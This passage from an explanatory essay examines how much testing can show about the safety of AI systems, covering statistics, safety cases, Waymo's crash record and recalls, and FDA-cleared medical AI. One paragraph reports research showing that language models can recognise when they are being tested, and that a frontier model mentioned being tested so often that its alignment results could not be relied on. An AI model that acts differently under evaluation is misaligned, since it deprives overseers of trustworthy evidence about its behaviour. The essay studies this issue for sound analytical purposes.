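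Failures can also come in clusters. A camera dazzled by low sun may misread one image after another and then work perfectly for weeks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers, the overall failure rate *x* and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

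(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*))^(*n* − 1)

If a system fails 1% of the time and its failures are independent, it has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If each failure instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that failures come in runs of about ten, the chance is 73%. The tester would then need nearly 3,000 successes in a row to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. When Salako and Zhao applied their method to a nuclear plant's protection system, they found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

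Poor records make this harder to check. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a program that decides whether a driverless car should brake. In their example, it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, braking unnecessarily twice and failing to brake twice. If the log records only "four failures", assessors can't tell how many were of each kind. They show that assessors who try to allow for this cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log may not show whether braking was necessary, because braking changed what happened next, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

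The rule of three also fails for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models had AUC scores between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

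Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models. But on an honesty test, at most about 6% of any model's outputs contained even a weak sign that it had recognised the test. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

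### Averages can hide a worse result

A system can be safer on average but more dangerous for some people. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cancers in every group of patients. A new tool misses 6% in nine tenths of patients and 20% in the remaining tenth, perhaps because its training data included few people like them. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, missed cases fall from 1,000 to 740, but among the 1,000 in the smaller group, they rise from 100 to 200.

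A test can easily miss a high error rate in a small subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If 20 of the diagnostic tool's 300 correctly diagnosed patients were over 80, the test rules out only error rates above about 14% for that age group. To show an error rate below 1% in each of ten groups, a tester needs about 300 error-free cases from every group, or 3,000 in total.

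The average human driver is a misleading benchmark for a similar reason. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. A sober, careful driver could therefore be in more danger after switching to a self-driving car that is only as safe as the average driver. Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems worry about the worst case.

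### How a safety case combines evidence

Testing alone often can't support a strong claim, so engineers combine it with other evidence in a safety case. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The warehouse robot mentioned earlier, whose circuit cuts the motor when anything comes within a metre, is a small example, with invented figures.

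The top claim is that, in one particular warehouse, a robot will hit a worker less than once in 1,000 years of operation.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Workers step in front of a moving robot at most 10 times a year | A year of camera footage |
| The sensor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them | 30,000 trials with dummies and no misses |
| The circuit cuts the motor whenever the sensor detects someone | A mathematical proof of the circuit's logic, and tests of the switch |
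| The robot then stops within a metre | Brake tests at full speed and load, on a dusty floor |

The argument is that 10 encounters a year, each with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, give at most one collision in 1,000 years. It doesn't rely on the learned software that plans the robot's routes. To support the same limit by testing alone, the company would need 3,000 robot-years without a collision, whereas it might finish 30,000 sensor trials in a few weeks.

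The strongest reason to doubt these tests is that the dummies may not resemble the workers. Suppose 1% of the people who step in front of a robot are crouching to pick something up, and the sensor misses 10% of those people. The overall miss rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, and the robot could hit someone every 100 years. If all the dummies were standing, even a million more trials wouldn't reveal the problem.

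The other sub-claims are uncertain too. If the company is 95% sure of each of the four, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 81% sure that all four are true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and that a safety case should treat this doubt formally.

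Safety cases are harder to write for general-purpose models, though some frontier developers have begun writing them. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional cases rely on a fixed specification and known ways of failing, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, so developers often argue that the model is no worse than what people used before.

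Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers start by looking for ways the system could cause harm. The usual example of this bias is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work largely as paperwork, and missed the fire hazard. The review also criticised the independent adviser, so an outside check doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

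One response is to make doubts a formal part of the case. Salako and Muhammad describe this as a feature of Assurance 2.0, a newer approach in which the writers explicitly address "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. This would at least give a reviewer something specific to challenge. But a team that never thought of crouching workers would not list them, so someone with no stake in the robot's approval should also look for defeaters.

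### What formal verification can add

The proof in the third row of the table is an example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. Testing covers only the inputs tried. For a simple circuit, a proof can therefore replace more testing of the logic than anyone could carry out.

Researchers can also prove some things about neural networks. Suppose one neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then be between 0.5 and 1.1. Software can calculate ranges like these for every layer in turn. If the score for "stop sign" stays above all the others, no image within the starting range can change the network's answer.

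The ranges can become too wide to be useful. If two neurons both output *x*, their difference is always zero, but a program that tracks only their ranges will calculate that it could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. More exact methods avoid this but take much longer, especially on large networks. Researchers have had more success with small networks for specific tasks, such as advising pilots how to avoid collisions.

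A proof also requires a specification, which engineers lack for things like pedestrians. They can prove that slightly brightening a photograph won't change a network's answer, but the original answer may be wrong.

A proof about software also doesn't cover the physical parts. The robot's switch can jam even if its circuit is logically perfect. A car with perfect software can still have a tyre or an engine fail on a motorway, so Zhao and colleagues set a minimum failure rate in their calculations.

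## Do driverless cars meet the requirement?

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test without a death would require. Waymo's crash figures are very good, but it recalled its driving software three times between December 2025 and June 2026, and similar incidents followed two of the repairs.

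### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. The rates are per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, and those that injured cyclists were 86% rarer.

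Waymo's researchers built the benchmark in three steps:

1. They took police-reported crashes and miles driven for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They raised the number of injury crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32% of them. They made no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
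3. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.

Waymo's own crashes come from the reports that every driverless operator must send to NHTSA, and they count whoever was at fault.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. It also has far fewer injury crashes than the local benchmark in all five of its areas. The local comparison is important because the choice of streets could affect the result more than the correction does. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix.

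The cars are new and often drive with nobody inside to injure, but neither fact seems to explain much of their good safety record. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Airbags fire whether or not a Waymo has a passenger, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

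The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The 82% would presumably be smaller in a comparison with them. Waymo's cars have also done their driving in cities with hardly any snow.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures are 169 and 88. A plausible reason is that careful driving can keep a car from running a red light but can't do much to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

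Waymo's staff wrote most of the peer-reviewed research behind these figures, including a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covers 56.7 million miles. But the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the totals. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars.

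### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would be enough to rule out only rates above 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for 2013. One fatal crash would raise that limit to about 1.7. Crashes count regardless of fault, including ones like the January 2025 crash in San Francisco, when a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person.

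The serious-injury figures give some indirect evidence about deaths. Only about three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or a death, and if all three had been fatal, the fatality rate would still have been about the national average. So the cars are unlikely to kill many more people than human drivers do, and they may well kill far fewer, but there isn't enough data yet to tell how many fewer. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver, though these results depend on how accurate the simulation was.

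The mileage has two other limits. It pools many versions of the software, because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025.

Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using a safety case and internal approval criteria. It treats the crash record as a later check on whether this process works, not as proof that the cars are safe enough. By the same reasoning, faults that get through the process are evidence against the process even when nobody is hurt.

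### Stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, soon documented 19 incidents, including one in which a student was still in the road.

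Waymo explained the problem in a recall report that the regulator, NHTSA, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and sent a correction to the whole fleet between November 5 and 17.

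The violations continued, and on November 20 the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. The company refused, and on December 1 it received its 20th citation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On December 10 it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. By mid-January Austin had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

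Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company's explanation doesn't match the videos. He points out that many of the cars didn't visibly slow down, whereas the recall report describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off. The dates may not fit the explanation either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the Atlanta district had counted six cases since May. If any of those happened before late August, the update can't have caused them.

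Koopman also counts the November update and the December recall as two failed repairs. That seems to be a mistake, since the remedy in the recall report is the software Waymo had already installed in November. One failed repair is still serious, because Waymo had announced that it worked. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

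At least one later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a violation in Austin on the morning of January 12. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

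No change to the prediction software would have prevented this. The car behaved correctly until it requested help, and then the assistant, who was there to guard against the software's uncertainty, made the error. Waymo could reduce such errors by, for instance, not letting assistants overrule a visible stop arm, but that would mean changing procedures as well as code.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and many districts have no cameras on their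 buses.

Waymo's broader defence is that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week without a collision and do better than people. People do break this law often. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year in the United States. But Waymo has not supported its claim with a published rate of violations per encounter, which would settle the matter.

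Koopman thinks Waymo's cars are much worse than human drivers. He divides their 24 violations in Austin by the roughly 200 cars in the local fleet and gets 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers. This exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's cars average more than 1,000 miles a week, perhaps five times as many as a private car. Per mile, the difference would be more like two or three to one. His comparison of repeat offences is stronger evidence. About 98% of the people ticketed by Austin's bus cameras in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so they are in effect one driver, and they kept committing the offence.

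Waymo's comparisons with people can also leave out part of what a careful driver does. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human in its model would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model starts from the moment the child appeared. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before that, given that it was passing an elementary school at drop-off time.

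### Freeway construction zones

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo again wrote, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on April 11 and 19, 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. One passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up past construction signs and lights, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day. In June it recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel.

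The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo finished installing it on June 29. The recall report says cars first returned to freeways on June 25, while press accounts put the return in July. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the return started in Phoenix on July 29.

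On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who said the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

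The ban has no end date, and the burden of proof on freeways has moved to Waymo, which has to show the department that its corrections work. The company replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. According to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets and continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. It still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

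The order doesn't contradict Waymo's crash figures, because none of them cover freeways. Waymo expanded onto roads where it had little evidence of its own about outcomes, and where a mistake at high speed can kill a road worker.

### Repairing faults that nobody fully understands

Both failures show that a low crash rate reveals little about any particular behaviour. No car hit anyone while passing a school bus in Austin, so none of the 24 violations appears in the crash table. The August update may have introduced a dangerous behaviour while injury figures stayed very low. Zhao and colleagues' calculation, in which a small doubt about a software update required many millions of extra miles of driving, is therefore a practical concern for Waymo.

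Waymo's engineers had a partial explanation for each fault. For the buses, they traced how the new prediction method led to the decision to move. This was enough to write a correction, but it evidently didn't explain everything that was going wrong. For the freeways, the recall report attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a problem with the car's priorities and the second with its perception, so they need different corrections. The updated software addressed both, but three cars still entered a closure in November.

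Rare faults are also hard to test for after a repair. Testers would have to send the repaired cars past about 3,000 closures without a mistake to rule out that they wrongly enter one in every 1,000. Waymo returned to freeways about five weeks after it paused. It can test many more closures in simulation, but simulations leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. The design researcher Wendy Ju told The Verge that without some understanding of everything that might happen, "it's hard to know what to design around".

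This gives some support to people who want evidence that comes from understanding the system, but it doesn't prove their case. Programmers also botch repairs to conventional software, whose code they can read, and a human assistant caused the violation on January 12. Better testing before the August release might have caught the school bus fault without anyone understanding the network better. Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network goes from camera images to driving decisions, and that this makes unusual cases harder to fix.

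A company can protect people from a fault it doesn't understand by keeping the system away from the situations that trigger it. Koopman says Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operating domain as soon as the violations became a pattern, by avoiding bus routes at school hours or using human drivers on those routes. Waymo did something similar on freeways. It also paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault as slowing but not stopping for water on faster roads.

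The company declined to keep its cars away from school buses, and its overall safety record is a weak reason for refusing. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, taking them all off the road would lead to more deaths, as the argument against delay implies. Keeping them away from school buses for a few hours a day would do very little harm by comparison.

### Cruise and Tesla

General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi service in December 2024, 14 months after a crash in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its software had misjudged the type of collision and the pedestrian's location. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had withheld video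 of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with the federal government.

The case also matters for the crash statistics, because they depend on what companies report. Independent researchers can recalculate Waymo's rates, but they can't easily find a crash that a company has left out. What the car did after the collision also made the pedestrian's injuries worse, and a count of crashes would not record that.

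In 2023 California stopped Cruise's driverless cars everywhere in the state. Rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, let it impose narrower restrictions, such as the freeway order against Waymo, and let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations.

Tesla has much less evidence that its cars can drive safely without a person. It has long published favourable crash figures for its driver-assistance software, but these measure the software and a human driver together, because someone at the wheel is supposed to take over when the software makes a mistake. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, 58 incident reports led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's self-driving technology. The Los Angeles Times reports that the agency also opened an investigation into Tesla's new robotaxi, the Cybercab, one day after it launched in Austin.

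### What the rules demand before release

US federal law does not require manufacturers to prove that driverless cars drive safely before deploying them. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it doesn't approve new vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags rather than driving skill. NHTSA can demand crash reports, investigate and press for recalls, but only after the cars are on the road. Federal regulation of driving software therefore resembles the 1906 drug law more than the 1962 law, which required proof that a drug worked before it could be sold.

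States regulate driving, and their rules differ considerably. California requires staged release, with a regulator controlling each stage. A company needs separate DMV permits to test with a human driver, to test without one and to offer a service to the public. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Texas required no permit until it passed a law in 2025 requiring driverless operators to get state authorisation. They get it largely by declaring that their vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails.

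Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to the drug model. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government has to authorise it as able to travel safely and lawfully without human control. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and to start a separate permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services in spring 2026.

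The Act's wording sets a higher bar than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk drivers. Koopman proposes almost the same standard but applies it to each specific situation, so good driving elsewhere can't make up for passing a stopped school bus. How strict the Act is will depend on whether the final principles judge driving on average or in each situation.

Many countries in Europe and Asia apply United Nations vehicle rules, which require an approval authority to accept a vehicle type before it is sold. One of these rules, Regulation 157, has been in force since 2021 and covers automated lane-keeping on motorways. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft covering automated driving in general and sent it to the main vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need an audited safety management system, a safety case, results from track and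 road tests, and a plan for monitoring the cars in use. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind these approvals. It belongs to a parallel one that leaves countries free to let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Engineers also have voluntary standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a car doesn't recognise a construction zone. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case for the whole system and an independent assessment of it. It gives developers long lists of hazards and weaknesses to consider, and requires them to track measurements, once the product is in use, that would show when a claim in the safety case is false. It doesn't set a number of test miles or an acceptable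 crash rate.

A claim that the car stays stopped for school buses would be easy to track in this way. After the first few violations in Austin, the developer would have to treat the claim as false and either repair the car or change where and when it drives. Waymo has a safety case and has arranged independent reviews of its approach, but federal law doesn't require a safety case, and NHTSA doesn't have to accept Waymo's before the cars carry passengers.

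## Do medical AI systems meet the requirement?

Companies need federal permission to sell most medical AI devices in the United States, but they seldom have to show that patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) counted the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, they found only three with a trial that measured patients' health.

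### Clearance by comparison

A maker can take one of three main routes to the market:

- 510(k) clearance is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.
- De Novo review is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. It has no predicate, so the maker has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.
- Premarket approval is for devices that could cause serious injury or illness, and requires clinical evidence.

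*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Of these, 668 took the 510(k) route, 20 went through De Novo review and three had premarket approval.

Under 510(k), the new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs, the maker has to show that the device is about as safe and effective and raises no new kinds of safety question. For example, the maker of a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might run it on a few hundred stored scans with known diagnoses and show that it catches about as many strokes as an earlier program. That wouldn't show that the earlier program had helped anyone, that doctors who get the alerts treat patients sooner, or that those patients recover better.

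Small losses can also add up over a chain of comparisons. Suppose the first program catches 90 strokes in every 100, and each successor may catch two fewer than its predicate and still count as equivalent. The sixth program could then catch only 80, even though each one passed its comparison. Nobody has shown that AI devices have declined like this, but the method doesn't rule it out. According to Lin and colleagues, about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices that contained no AI.

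The comparison is a reasonable test for some products. Many AI devices do modest jobs, such as sharpening an image or measuring an organ, and a trial to measure deaths would be out of proportion to their risk. People who hold the graded claim could accept 510(k) for these devices but object to it for a program that decides which scans a specialist sees first.

### The search for trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues took their list of devices from the FDA's database and a radiology catalogue. They searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for each device's name with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of 510(k) decisions and looked for publications from those trials.

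| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial whose main measure was patients' health | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, and companies sponsored 32. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues call the 34 trials prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but they class four as retrospective in their breakdown.

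The search probably missed some trials. The researchers couldn't read every 510(k) summary, and a summary can't list a trial that began after the FDA published it. They seem to have missed MASAI, a Swedish breast screening study that is the best-known trial in the field. The trial is registered, and the software it tested has FDA authorisation, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. But the review's breakdown lists no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States.

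Even if the true number of devices with evidence about patients' health were ten times as high, it would be only about 2% of the total. But many of the other devices have had some clinical testing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, no study for 218, and no clear information for 180. Lin and colleagues could tell when some makers had collected their data, and more than four fifths of those makers had used only existing records. A study of existing records can estimate a device's accuracy, but it can't measure what doctors do with the output.

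The review also doesn't compare AI devices with non-AI devices, which often reach the market by the same route, so it can't show that AI devices are unusually poorly tested. The lack of trials means that a hospital choosing between AI devices usually can't find out whether they help. It doesn't mean that the devices are unsafe or ineffective, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out.

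### What makers disclose

If a hospital knew what data the maker had used, it could partly make up for missing trials by checking whether the test patients resembled its own. But of the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues read, 47% didn't report the study design, 53% didn't give a sample size, and 96% didn't describe the participants' demographics. Only 9% reported how well the device worked in different groups, such as men and women.

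When makers reported a sample size, the median was 300, so even a test with no errors would rule out only error rates above about 1%.

Makers reported results for different groups for 19% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, up from 3% of earlier ones, but the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, fewer than a fifth of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears).

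European makers don't seem to be more open. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored 14 radiology products on the European market by how much of the information the researchers looked for was public. The scores ranged from 6% to 61%. Most of the makers published nothing about how they had collected their training data or who was in it.

These studies cover only public information. Makers may give regulators more than they publish, so a missing figure doesn't prove that nobody calculated it. But doctors have to rely on the public information when they choose and use the devices.

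### What recalls reveal

Recalls offer a rough check on whether devices with less evidence turn out worse. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

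Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But much of this difference may come from the type of product, because makers recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2% of standalone programs. After adjusting for such factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap almost completely.

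Recalls are also a poor measure of an AI system's accuracy. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include those of a scanner whose lubricating grease left marks on head images and of devices with weak batteries. A program that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, because each missed tumour looks like an ordinary failure to spot a cancer early. Measuring accuracy takes a study that compares the program's answers with what later happened to patients.

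### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, one of the most widely used medical AI systems, before outsiders had done such a study. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. It came with Epic's record software and had not gone through FDA clearance. Its failure is therefore not evidence against the 510(k) route, although Abulibdeh and colleagues cite it as a warning about AI devices.

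A 2021 study by Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Random alerts for 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model's 33% was better than chance but not by much. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. At other hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

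The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that the pneumonia researchers had chosen because they could read and correct it. But Epic's model was proprietary, and a simple model protects patients only if someone with medical knowledge examines the weights and asks, for instance, why an antibiotic prescription should count as an early sign of sepsis.

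Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits.

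It still produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alert level at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, out of every 1,000 patients, that works out as follows:

- 41 develop sepsis, and the model catches about 25 of them
- 959 don't, and the model raises an alert for about 163 of them

Only about 13% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, though the figure was 26% at the best site. The 60% detection rate leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of their first evaluation, before a blood count was available. They were excluded because Epic advises against using its early scores. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases.

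The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

When the model caught a case of sepsis, the typical alert came between one and seven hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting it. That could be long enough to save lives, but the study measured accuracy and timing, not whether patients survived because of the alerts. By August 2025, four years after Wong, Otles and colleagues had published their results, 95 organisations were using the better version, while more than 100 still used the original.

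### The MASAI trial

Transpara, a neural network that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, is the clearest case of an opaque medical system with strong outcome evidence. The MASAI trial tested it by randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

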